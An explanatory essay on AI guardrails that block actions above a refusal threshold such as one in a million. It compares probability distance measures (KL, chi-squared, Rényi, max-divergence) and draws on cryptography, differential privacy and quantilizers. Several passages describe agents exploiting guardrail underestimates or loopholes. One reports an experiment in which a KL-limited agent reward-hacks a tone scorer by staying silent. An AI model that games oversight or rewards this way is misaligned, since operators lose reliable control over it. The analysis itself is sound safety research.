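# Relative versus additive error in estimates of tiny catastrophe probabilities

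## What does a refusal threshold of one in a million ask of a probability estimate?

The additive error of a probability estimate is the difference between the estimate and the true probability. Its relative error is the factor by which the two differ or, in another common usage, the difference divided by the true probability. For a coin toss or a rain forecast, an estimate that is close by one measure is usually close by the other, but for a very small probability the additive error can be tiny while the relative error is large. If an event has a probability of one in 100,000, an estimate of one in ten million has an additive error of less than 0.00001 but is a hundred times too low.

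The distinction between relative and additive error matters for some proposed AI safety designs. In these designs, a component called a guardrail estimates the chance that each action an AI system is about to take will lead to some specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate reaches a fixed refusal threshold. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for checking every action this way, since tests before deployment are only spot checks and a system may behave differently once it is in use. Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also includes this kind of check, with a threshold its designers choose. The threshold for catastrophic harms would have to be very low, and we use one in a million from here on.

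### Odds, log-odds and the running example

Here *p* is the true probability that an action causes a catastrophe, and *q* is the guardrail's estimate of *p*. For now, *p* can be read as the fraction of actions that cause a catastrophe, among all actions alike in every respect that matters.

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.9 gives odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Risks of one in a million and one in a billion differ by less than 0.000001 in probability but by about 6.9 in log-odds.

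The odds ratio of the truth to the estimate is one set of odds divided by the other, which rearranges to

(*p*/*q*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

The odds ratio is the ratio of the probabilities, *p*/*q*, multiplied by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). This second factor can be large when the probabilities are large. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 it equals 5, so the odds ratio is 9 although the probabilities differ only by a factor of 1.8. When *p* and *q* are both tiny, as they are for catastrophe risks, the second factor is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the probabilities.

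Suppose an action has a true risk of one in 100,000 (1e-5), the guardrail estimates one in ten million (1e-7), and the refusal threshold is one in a million (1e-6). The additive error is 0.0000099, but the odds ratio between the true risk and the estimate is 100.001. The guardrail releases the action even though its risk is ten times the threshold, and to the operator it appears to be ten times below it.

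The second usage of relative error, the difference divided by the true probability, is a poor guide to underestimates like this one because it can never exceed 100%. Here it is 99%, and an estimate of 1e-12 would have almost the same relative error. Expressing the error as a factor shows the difference, since this estimate is 100 times too low and 1e-12 would be ten million times too low.

A single release at a risk of 1e-5 will almost certainly do no harm. The trouble comes with repetition.

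| Risk per action | Expected catastrophes in a million actions | Chance of at least one in a million | Expected catastrophes in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 (the estimate) | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1e-6 (the threshold) | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1e-5 (the truth) | 10 | 99.995% | 10,000 |

The third column assumes that the actions are independent. On the same assumption an operator who trusted the estimate would expect to get through about 6.9 million actions before the chance of a catastrophe reached one half. At the true risk it takes about 69,000. (If the catastrophe is one that nobody survives, expected counts above one mean little, and the chance of at least one is the figure to look at.)

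Assuming that a guardrail makes the same hundredfold mistake every time is pessimistic, but there is no reason to expect its mistakes to be random. Bengio's list of open problems includes an agent that has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Even without such learning, an agent that proposes many actions and carries out the ones that pass will act disproportionately on underestimates, because dangerous actions pass only when the guardrail has underestimated their risk.

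Most of the difficulty lies near the threshold. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation behind that design, gives a toy example in which the guardrail puts the chance of harm from answering a question about a toxin at 30% and withholds the answer. If 30% is right, an estimate a thousand times too low would still lead to refusal at a threshold of one in a million. But an action whose true risk is ten times the threshold is allowed if the estimate is more than ten times too low.

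### What the threshold says about costs

A refusal threshold can simply be decreed, but it can also be derived from what is at stake. Suppose that an action brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a cost *C* if it causes a catastrophe, while refusing it brings neither. The expected value of releasing the action is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*,

and this is positive exactly when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). In terms of odds the condition is tidier still: release if *p*/(1 − *p*) is below *B*/*C*. So a threshold of one in a million amounts to a judgement that the catastrophe would be about a million times as bad as the action is good.

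*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which argues that limits on AI risk should start from expected harm, notes that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. If the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, is a billion dollars, a threshold of one in a million suits an action worth about $1,000. For an action worth one dollar, the threshold would be one in a billion.

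The derivation also shows what a mistake costs. Call the threshold *t*, equal to *B*/(*B* + *C*). The expected value of releasing the action then simplifies to *B*(1 − *p*/*t*). When *p* is above *t* this is negative, and the regret of releasing the action, meaning the expected loss compared with refusing it, is

*B*(*p*/*t* − 1).

Measured in units of *B*, the regret depends only on the true risk divided by the threshold. In the running example that ratio is 10, so the expected loss from each wrong release is nine times the action's benefit. Now suppose *C* is a million times *B*, which makes the threshold one in a million, and the true risk is 1% while the estimate is close to zero. The ratio is then about 10,000 and the expected loss is about 9,999 times the benefit, even though an additive error of one percentage point would be excellent in most forecasting.

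Relative and additive accuracy give very different protection. If the estimate is never more than *k* times too low, every action the guardrail releases has a true risk below *kt*, and the regret stays under (*k* − 1)*B*. With *k* = 2, a wrong release loses less than the action was worth, and the designers can rule out wrong releases by refusing at *t*/2 instead of *t*. If the estimate is instead never more than ε too low, the bound on regret becomes *B*ε/*t*, which is 10,000*B* for ε = 0.01 and *t* = 1e-6. A safety margin doesn't help in this case, because subtracting 0.01 from a threshold of one in a million leaves a negative number, and the guardrail would have to refuse everything. An additive guarantee is useful only when ε is well below one in a million, and at that point it is about as demanding as a relative one.

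Overestimates can also do harm, though there is some case for a guardrail that errs on the high side. A wrong release can lose far more than a wrong refusal, which loses at most *B*, and *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts abundant caution ahead of perfect calibration where catastrophes are concerned. But a threshold of one in a million implies that a million needless refusals of harmless actions lose as much as one catastrophe. A guardrail that overestimates every risk a hundredfold refuses everything with a true risk of 1e-8 or more, which may be nearly everything worth doing. Bengio lists avoiding massive overestimates as an open problem, alongside errors in the other direction.

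The derivation treats each action separately and allows benefits to offset catastrophes, so it would permit a billion actions just under the threshold, which would lead to about a thousand catastrophes. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe over a billion actions to 1% requires an average risk per action of about 1e-11. Bengio and colleagues use one threshold for each answer the system releases and another for the whole deployment.

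### Where such numbers come from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, traces aviation's best-known probability limit to an overall accident rate. When British regulators certified Concorde, they took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to the design of the aircraft's systems. This gave a limit of 1e-7 per hour for all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided this limit equally among them. The resulting limit of 1e-9 per flight hour for each failure still applies.

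The same guidance states its numerical tolerance as a factor. For a catastrophic failure condition, a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 1e-9, and the FAA may accept a larger factor case by case. An additive tolerance of even one in a million would make the limit meaningless. Meeting the limit is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and the FAA generally does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

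The one-in-a-million figure in health regulation comes from rules on cancer-causing drugs given to farm animals. In 1961 the statisticians Mantel and Bryan proposed treating a risk of one in 100 million as safe. Mantel said of that number, "We just pulled it out of a hat" (quoted in Kelly, 1991). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it in a 1973 proposal, but its final rule of 1977 replaced it with one in a million, which it described as "of insignificant public health concern". In *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) called the one-in-a-million figure completely arbitrary and found no agency that could document its origin.

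Arbitrary or not, the one-in-a-million threshold is still in use. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA assumes that a residue matching a maximum lifetime cancer risk of one in a million in test animals does not significantly increase the risk for people who eat the meat. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also bases its screening levels for contaminants on a target cancer risk of one in a million, according to an EPA list of questions and answers.

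These figures can't be applied directly to a guardrail because they measure different things. The health figure is a risk over one person's lifetime. The aviation figure is a risk per hour for one kind of failure, and a guardrail's would be a risk per action, for a system that might take billions of actions. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

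### Log loss and KL divergence

Developers seldom train or judge a predictor by its relative error, since that would require knowing the true probabilities. Instead, they use a penalty they can compute from outcomes, most commonly log loss. If the predictor gave an event probability *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01 and 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5.

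If the event's true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

−*p* ln(*q*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. Even the perfect forecaster pays something, because the event itself is uncertain. The excess loss is what a forecaster pays on average beyond that minimum:

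*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The same expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate from the truth for a yes/no event. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster always says 40%. The forecaster's average log loss is 0.6325, against 0.6109 for one who always says 30%, so the excess is 0.0216 nats. The formula gives the same excess as the sum of two terms, 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.0863 and 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.1079. If the true frequency is 40% and the forecast is 30%, the excess is 0.0226, because the average now uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate affects the first term only through its logarithm, which the formula multiplies by the true probability of rain.

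## Which measures of closeness keep a rare event rare?

KL divergence is one of several standard measures of how close a predictor's probabilities are to the true ones, and these measures differ greatly in what they guarantee about a rare event. The formula above covers a single yes/no event, but a predictor may instead give probabilities to many detailed outcomes, such as every way an action could turn out. Let *P* be the true distribution over these outcomes and *Q* the predictor's. A catastrophe is then a set *A* of outcomes, with true probability *p* = *P*(*A*) and estimate *q* = *Q*(*A*).

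Suppose the guardrail estimates *q* at 1e-7, and its designers have shown that *Q* is within 0.01 of *P* on one of the measures. Depending on the measure, the resulting upper bound on the true probability of catastrophe could be as low as 1.01e-7 or, using the crudest argument, as high as 7%.

### Total variation

The total variation between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event. (Some authors use a definition that makes it twice as large.) Since the catastrophe is one of the events, a total variation of *d* implies

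*p* ≤ *q* + *d*.

No better bound is possible. Moving probability *d* in *Q* from harmless outcomes to catastrophic ones raises the probability of catastrophe to exactly *q* + *d*. No event's probability changes by more than *d*, so the total variation is *d*. With *d* = 0.01, the probability of catastrophe is 0.0100001, about 100,000 times the estimate.

The bound is purely additive. It allows a true probability of 1% whether the estimate is 1e-7, 1e-12 or zero, so a lower estimate gives the operator almost no further reassurance.

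### KL divergence

Over many outcomes, the KL divergence with the truth first is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x*. This is the predictor's excess log loss. The best-known way to turn it into a statement about events is Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore limits the total variation to 0.071, and the true probability of catastrophe to about 7%.

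A much sharper bound comes from the data-processing inequality, which states that lumping outcomes together can never increase the divergence. Lump them into just two groups, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and write kl(*p*‖*q*) for the KL divergence of that yes/no event. The proof is short, because the full divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = kl(*p*‖*q*) + *p* × (divergence within *A*) + (1 − *p*) × (divergence outside *A*).

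The last two parts measure how well *Q* spreads probability among the catastrophic outcomes and among the harmless ones. Neither can be negative, so kl(*p*‖*q*) is at most KL(*P*‖*Q*). The two divergences are equal when the predictor is right about everything except the total probability of catastrophe. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses the same reduction to a yes/no event for a family of divergences.

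Pinsker's inequality follows from this bound by a further step, which loses nearly all of the divergence's sensitivity to *q* when the event is rare. Hold *p* fixed and let *q* move away from it. The divergence kl(*p*‖*q*) changes at the rate (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), while 2(*p* − *q*)² changes at the rate 4(*q* − *p*). Because *q*(1 − *q*) never exceeds 1/4, the divergence grows at least as fast. Both quantities are zero at *q* = *p*, so kl(*p*‖*q*) is at least 2(*p* − *q*)², which is Pinsker's inequality for one event. The argument replaces the factor 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) with 4, its value at *q* = 1/2, but at *q* = 1e-7 the factor is about ten million.

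No formula gives the largest *p* that a given divergence allows, but the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it can be computed numerically and that the result is always at least as tight as Pinsker's bound. For *q* = 1e-7 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the largest *p* is 0.0012, which is about 60 times smaller than Pinsker's 7% but still 12,000 times the estimate.

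KL divergence does penalise large ratios, only very weakly. A lemma in *Sharp phase transitions in high-dimensional changepoint detection* (2024) shows how weakly. When *p* is at least *e*² (about 7.4) times *q* and no more than a half,

kl(*p*‖*q*) ≥ ½ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

If the estimate falls from 1e-7 to 1e-14, a further factor of ten million, the largest true probability compatible with 0.01 nats falls only from 0.0012 to 0.00043.

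The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(*Q*‖*P*), with the estimate first, averages the log-ratio over the outcomes that are likely under *Q*, and some methods of approximate inference minimise this version. An event with almost no probability under *Q* then contributes almost nothing directly. For tiny *q*, the condition that the divergence is at most *D* reduces to −ln(1 − *p*) ≤ *D*, so *p* can be as large as 1 − *e*^(−*D*). For 0.01 nats that is 0.00995, almost the same as under total variation. Estimating a 1% risk as exactly zero gives a divergence of only about 0.01 nats in this direction, but an infinite divergence with the truth first.

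Pinsker's inequality guarantees an additive error of at most one in a million only if the KL divergence is at most 2e-12 nats. The data-processing bound allows a much larger divergence. When the estimate is 1e-7 and the truth is the first argument of the divergence, 1.6e-6 nats is small enough to keep *p* below 1.1e-6. This is still tiny, since the rain forecaster's excess loss of 0.0216 nats is some 13,000 times as large. In the running example the divergence is only 3.6e-5 nats.

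### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

A natural way to make errors on rare events more expensive is to divide by the estimated probability. The chi-squared divergence does this:

χ²(*P*,*Q*) = Σ (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))²/*Q*(*x*).

The data-processing inequality holds here as well. For a yes/no event the sum has two terms, which add up to (*p* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranging gives

*p* ≤ *q* + √(χ² × *q*(1 − *q*)),

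with equality, as before, when the predictor errs only on the total probability of catastrophe. For *q* = 1e-7 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the true probability is at most 3.2e-5.

This is the first bound that really shrinks with the estimate, though only in proportion to its square root. An estimate a hundred times smaller lowers the bound about tenfold, so the largest possible ratio of the true probability to the estimate rises from about 317 to about 3,200. The bound shrinks this way only if the estimate is in the denominator. With the true probability there instead, the bound goes back to about 1%.

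The Rényi divergences extend this idea to a whole family, with a parameter *α* called the order. For orders above one,

D_α(*P*‖*Q*) = 1/(*α* − 1) × ln Σ *P*(*x*)^*α* *Q*(*x*)^(1 − *α*).

Rényi divergences of higher order give more weight to outcomes whose true probability is a large multiple of the estimate. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, and it equals the KL divergence at order one and ln(1 + χ²) at order two (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*).

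The standard bound on a single event is the probability-preservation inequality:

*p* ≤ (*q* × *e*^(D_α))^((*α* − 1)/*α*).

The proof uses the ratio *L* = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The probability *p* is the average under *Q* of *L* times an indicator that equals one on the event and zero elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, *p* is at most *q*^((*α* − 1)/*α*) times the 1/*α* power of the average of *L*^*α* under *Q*. Substituting the definition of the divergence gives the bound above. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives this argument for every order above one, including infinity. Equality holds when *P* is *Q* conditioned on the event, in which case *p* = 1 and the divergence is −ln(*q*) at every order.

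The inequality is loose when the divergence is small. At order two, with a divergence of 0.01, it allows a true probability of 3.2e-4, ten times what the chi-squared bound allows for nearly the same closeness. It is loose because the proof leaves out the harmless outcomes, on which *P* and *Q* must also nearly agree. Applying data processing to the yes/no event accounts for those outcomes and lowers the bound to 3.2e-5 at order two and 4.0e-7 at order ten.

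*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that as the order approaches one, the Renyi divergence shrinks, but so does the exponent in the bound, which weakens the guarantee. At order 1.01, the inequality allows a true probability of 0.85 when the estimate is 1e-7. At high orders, the factor between truth and estimate is roughly *q*^(−1/*α*), so keeping it below two at 1e-7 requires an order of about 24. At any finite order, this factor grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

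### Max-divergence

Only at infinite order does the dependence on *q* disappear. The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the true probability of any event exceeds the estimate:

D_∞(*P*‖*Q*) = ln max (*P*(*A*)/*Q*(*A*)),

where the maximum is over all events. The bound on a single event follows at once:

*p* ≤ *e*^(D_∞) × *q*.

The bound holds with equality for the event with the largest ratio of true to estimated probability. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the maximum ratio is the same whether it is taken over events or over single outcomes. If no outcome is more than *c* times as likely as the predictor estimates, then no event is either, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes.

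With a max-divergence of 0.01, an estimate can be too low by a factor of at most about 1.01, whether the estimate is 1e-7 or any other value. The hundredfold underestimate in the running example requires a max-divergence of at least ln(100), about 4.6, so any limit below that excludes it.

A limit on max-divergence from the truth rules out large underestimates of risk, but not large overestimates. For example, a guardrail that always estimates the probability of harm at 50% has a max-divergence of at most ln(2), because no true probability can be more than twice its estimate. It never underestimates a risk by more than a factor of two, but it refuses everything. Ruling out large overestimates requires a separate limit on D_∞(*Q*‖*P*).

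The table compares the bounds. The third column gives each measure's value in the running example, where the true risk is 1e-5 and the estimate is 1e-7, assuming the predictor is right about everything else.

| Measure | Largest true probability if the estimate is 1e-7 and the measure is 0.01 | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0e-2 | 9.9e-6 |
| KL, truth first, by Pinsker alone | 7.1e-2 | 3.6e-5 |
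| KL, truth first, by data processing | 1.2e-3 | 3.6e-5 |
| KL, estimate first | 1.0e-2 | 9.4e-6 |
| Chi-squared, estimate in the denominator | 3.2e-5 | 9.8e-4 |
| Rényi of order ten | 4.0e-7 | 3.3 |
| Max-divergence | 1.01e-7 | 4.6 |

A predictor that makes the hundredfold mistake would pass a limit of 0.01 on total variation, KL divergence in either direction, and chi-squared, in most cases easily. It would fail by a wide margin on Rényi divergence of order ten and on max-divergence.

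The table shows how much each guarantee constrains the estimate at a probability of 1e-7, but its rows do not describe equally good predictors. A max-divergence of 0.01 is a far stronger condition than a total variation of 0.01, and any predictor that meets the first also meets the second.

### Cryptography and privacy

Cryptographers face a version of this problem when a program only approximates the scheme whose security they have analysed. An attacker's chance of success against the ideal scheme is tiny, and it must stay tiny against the approximation. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017) studies this for BLISS, a digital signature scheme. To sign a message, the software draws random numbers using a stored table of probabilities, each rounded to a finite number of bits. Cryptographers need to know how many bits to keep so that rounding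 does not make forgery noticeably easier.

The precision required depends on the measure of closeness. For a version of the signature scheme with 192-bit security, an analysis based on total variation (which cryptographers call statistical distance) requires 192 bits of precision. The error it allows is additive, so it must be smaller than the smallest chance of forgery that the proof has to cover. An earlier analysis based on KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality requires 97 bits. Bai and colleagues remark that for unlikely events Pinsker's inequality is useful only if the KL divergence is very small. With max-divergence, 57 bits are enough if the attacker sees no more than 2^42 signatures.

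With max-divergence, the required precision rises with the number of signatures because rounding errors compound. If rounding changes each stored probability by a factor of at most 1 + 2^(−*b*), where *b* is the number of bits, then over *N* random draws the combined factor can reach (1 + 2^(−*b*))^*N*. For 2^64 signatures, max-divergence requires 79 bits, while the KL analysis needs only 65 in a version with 128-bit security.

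Unlike the designers of a guardrail, the cryptographers also know the exact probabilities and choose the rounding themselves, so they can make the relative error as small as they like and prove that it is small.

Researchers on privacy draw the distinction between relative and additive error in their definitions. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database while revealing little about any one person in it. In its pure form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor *e*^*ε*. This is a limit on max-divergence in both directions. The approximate form adds an allowance *δ*:

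*P*(*A*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *Q*(*A*) + *δ*.

The allowance makes many methods much easier to analyse, but it gives no protection against events rarer than *δ*. A program that publishes the entire database with probability *δ*, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the approximate definition. Practitioners therefore choose a *δ* far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. If a guardrail had a guarantee of this form, a *δ* of 1e-5 would be enough to allow the running example.

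### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2015 that AI systems choose their actions under a limit on the probability ratio. She reasoned that a system which simply maximises a flawed measure of success may find an action that scores extremely well but is disastrous. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by the flawed measure and picks at random from the top fraction *f*.

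Choosing from the top fraction *f* of the base distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*f*, so the max-divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/*f*). If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a catastrophe with probability 1e-8, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes one with probability at most 1e-6. This bound holds even if nobody knows beforehand which actions are catastrophic. Expected harm that the measure used to rank actions leaves out also grows by a factor of at most 1/*f*. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) proves the more general result that max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the expected values of any non-negative quantity under the two distributions.

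According to the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no strategy can have a better guarantee for the same gain in measured success, because an adversary can place all of the hidden cost on whichever action the strategy has made most over-represented. The post adds that an agent which maximises a mixture of measured success and how usual an action is tends to settle on a single action. If there is a continuous range of actions, the hidden cost then has no limit.

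The guarantee is useful only under three conditions. First, the base distribution must be very safe, because the quantilizer multiplies its risk. Second, the hidden effects must be mainly harmful. If ordinary actions carry large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them. *When to use quantilization* concludes that in the unbounded case only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Third, some actions must be both fairly common in the base distribution and much better than average, or there is no reason to depart from imitation.

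Repetition weakens quantilizers the same way it weakens the cryptographic bound. A system that makes two separate decisions, choosing from the top eighth each time, can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as the base distribution does. Choosing from the top eighth of all pairs would limit the factor to eight. After twenty separate decisions, each from the top half, the factor for a particular sequence can exceed a million. If harms add up from one decision to the next, the expected total is still at most doubled. The compounding matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions that are harmless individually.

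### When the reference is itself an estimate

Developers of language models already use a related limit based on KL divergence. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs, they commonly penalise it for drifting too far from a base model trained to imitate human text. If the trained model is the first argument of the divergence and the base model is the second, the penalty discourages actions to which the base model gives very low probability and forbids those to which it gives zero probability.

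The protection depends on the size of the KL budget. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a simple bound that is useful for large divergences:

*p* ≤ (*D* + ln 2)/ln(1/*q*),

where *p* is now the agent's probability of some behaviour, *q* the base model's and *D* the divergence between them. Suppose the base model gives a behaviour a probability of 1e-7 over a whole conversation. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can raise that to about 0.66. With 20 nats it can make the behaviour certain, since certainty costs ln(1/*q*), or 16.1 nats.

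Another difficulty is that the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can be close in KL divergence to an imitator that is close to a trusted human, and still be infinitely far from the human. Suppose the human never takes some forbidden action and the imitator takes it with a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from human to imitator is only 0.005 nats. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from agent to imitator is zero, but the divergence from agent to human is infinite because the agent sometimes takes the forbidden action.

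Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule over all computable hypotheses about how the human behaves, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For every hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both fit the past data equally well. If describing the event and the switch takes *n* extra bits of program, the switching hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−*n*) times the weight of the original. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward while diverging from the imitator by roughly *n* bits. This holds even if the humans who supplied the data would never behave that way.

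More training data helps little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation would be worse, because under a limit on total variation the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

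An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. When its total divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored tone gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs.

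Since *e*^10 is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget would let an agent imitate only a kind of conversation that makes up one in 22,000 of the data. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. They conclude that the agent, though within 10 nats of the model of human behaviour, was probably more than 10 nats from real human behaviour. The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also does not test the claim, on which the theorem relies, that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple. But it does show a real agent exploiting the probability that an imitator assigns to simple, unhuman behaviour.

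A limit on max-divergence from the same imitator would not have removed the problem, because the imitator overestimates how often the human would take forbidden actions. If it gives such an action a probability of 0.5%, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% may take it up to half of the time. In a guardrail, an overestimate of this kind would lead to a needless refusal, but when the imitator serves as the reference for an agent, it allows the agent to take the forbidden action more often. A Bayesian predictor is much better protected against underestimates than against overestimates, because the posterior weight of the true theory limits the factor by which it can underestimate a probability.

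As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that errs in the other direction. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the human. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models as a substitute where catastrophes are possible.

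### The price of a factor guarantee

Max-divergence is the best measure for a guardrail, but it is also the hardest to bound, because it depends on the single outcome where the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is largest. KL divergence averages the log of that ratio over all outcomes.

Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 1e-9 and the predictor gives it 1e-15. The max-divergence is then at least 13.8, a factor of a million. The same error adds about 1.3e-8 nats to the KL divergence. A test on a million random outcomes would have one chance in a thousand of including this outcome.

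Max-divergence can be infinite even when an approximation is very good. Suppose two bell curves have standard deviation one and centres 0.14 apart. The KL divergence between them is about 0.01 nats, and the Rényi divergence of order *α* is *α* times as large, by a formula that van Erven and Harremoës give for normal distributions. The max-divergence is infinite because the ratio between the curves grows without limit in the tails. The estimates can still be useful. If the predictor has the lower curve and the truth is the higher one, an upper-tail event that the predictor puts at 1e-7 has a true probability of about 2.1e-7. The 0.0012 in the table is a worst case, and an error as smooth as this one does far less damage. But a KL divergence of 0.01 nats is compatible with either, so the designers can't tell from it alone which they have.

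Language models avoid infinite max-divergence on texts of limited length because their final step gives every possible next token some probability. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the divergence is small. It lowers the average log loss on the data, and a low average guarantees at most a small KL divergence. Designers could also set a minimum for the estimates, but a minimum of 1e-7 would not change the running example, and a minimum at the refusal threshold would block every action.

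A guardrail needs less than a bound on the full max-divergence. Its risk estimate has to be accurate to within a suitable factor only for the harm it must prevent, and only where the true risk is at or above the threshold. But the estimate must be that accurate for each action the guardrail judges, including actions unlike any in its training data. A small average error over many queries doesn't ensure this, because the error on a few of them can still be large.

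## How wrong can a predictor with near-optimal average loss be at the threshold?

A predictor can have an average log loss very close to the best possible and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred at the refusal threshold. Rare events add so little to the average that even large mistakes about them barely change it.

### What the hundredfold mistake costs

When *p* and *q* are both tiny, the formula for excess log loss simplifies to

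*p* ln(*p*/*q*) − (*p* − *q*).

In the running example, the first part is 1e-5 × ln(100), or 4.6e-5, and the second is 0.99e-5. The difference is the 3.6e-5 nats given earlier for this mistake. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 49% chance of landing heads has an excess loss of 2.0e-4 nats, more than five times as much. Under squared error, another common proper scoring rule, the excess loss in the running example is (*p* − *q*)², or about 1e-10.

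If an estimate is *k* times too low, the excess log loss is *p*(ln *k* − 1 + 1/*k*), where *p* is the true probability. This excess is proportional to *p* and grows only logarithmically with *k*. If an estimate is *k* times too high, the excess is *p*(*k* − 1 − ln *k*).

| True probability | Estimate | Error | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 5e-6 | 2 times too low | 1.9e-6 | 2.5e-11 |
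| 1e-5 | 1e-7 | 100 times too low | 3.6e-5 | 9.8e-11 |
| 1e-5 | 1e-9 | 10,000 times too low | 8.2e-5 | 1.0e-10 |
| 1e-4 | 1e-7 | 1,000 times too low | 5.9e-4 | 1.0e-8 |
| 1e-2 | 1e-7 | 100,000 times too low | 0.105 | 1.0e-4 |
| 1e-7 | 1e-5 | 100 times too high | 9.4e-6 | 9.8e-11 |
| 1e-5 | 1e-3 | 100 times too high | 9.4e-4 | 9.8e-7 |

Swapping the truth and the estimate in the running example cuts the excess log loss to about a quarter. But for a fixed true risk of 1e-5, a hundredfold overestimate adds 26 times as much excess log loss as a hundredfold underestimate. Training on log loss therefore discourages overestimates of a given risk more strongly than underestimates by the same factor, although wrong releases are the more harmful mistake.

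Suppose the guardrail makes the hundredfold mistake on one query in a thousand and reports the true risk on the rest. Its average loss is 3.6e-8 nats above the minimum. A test on a million queries would include about a thousand of the misjudged ones, with a 1% chance that any of them ends in catastrophe. If none does, the mistaken guardrail has a slightly lower average loss than one that always reports the true risk, because its loss on each misjudged query is 1e-7 nats instead of 1e-5.

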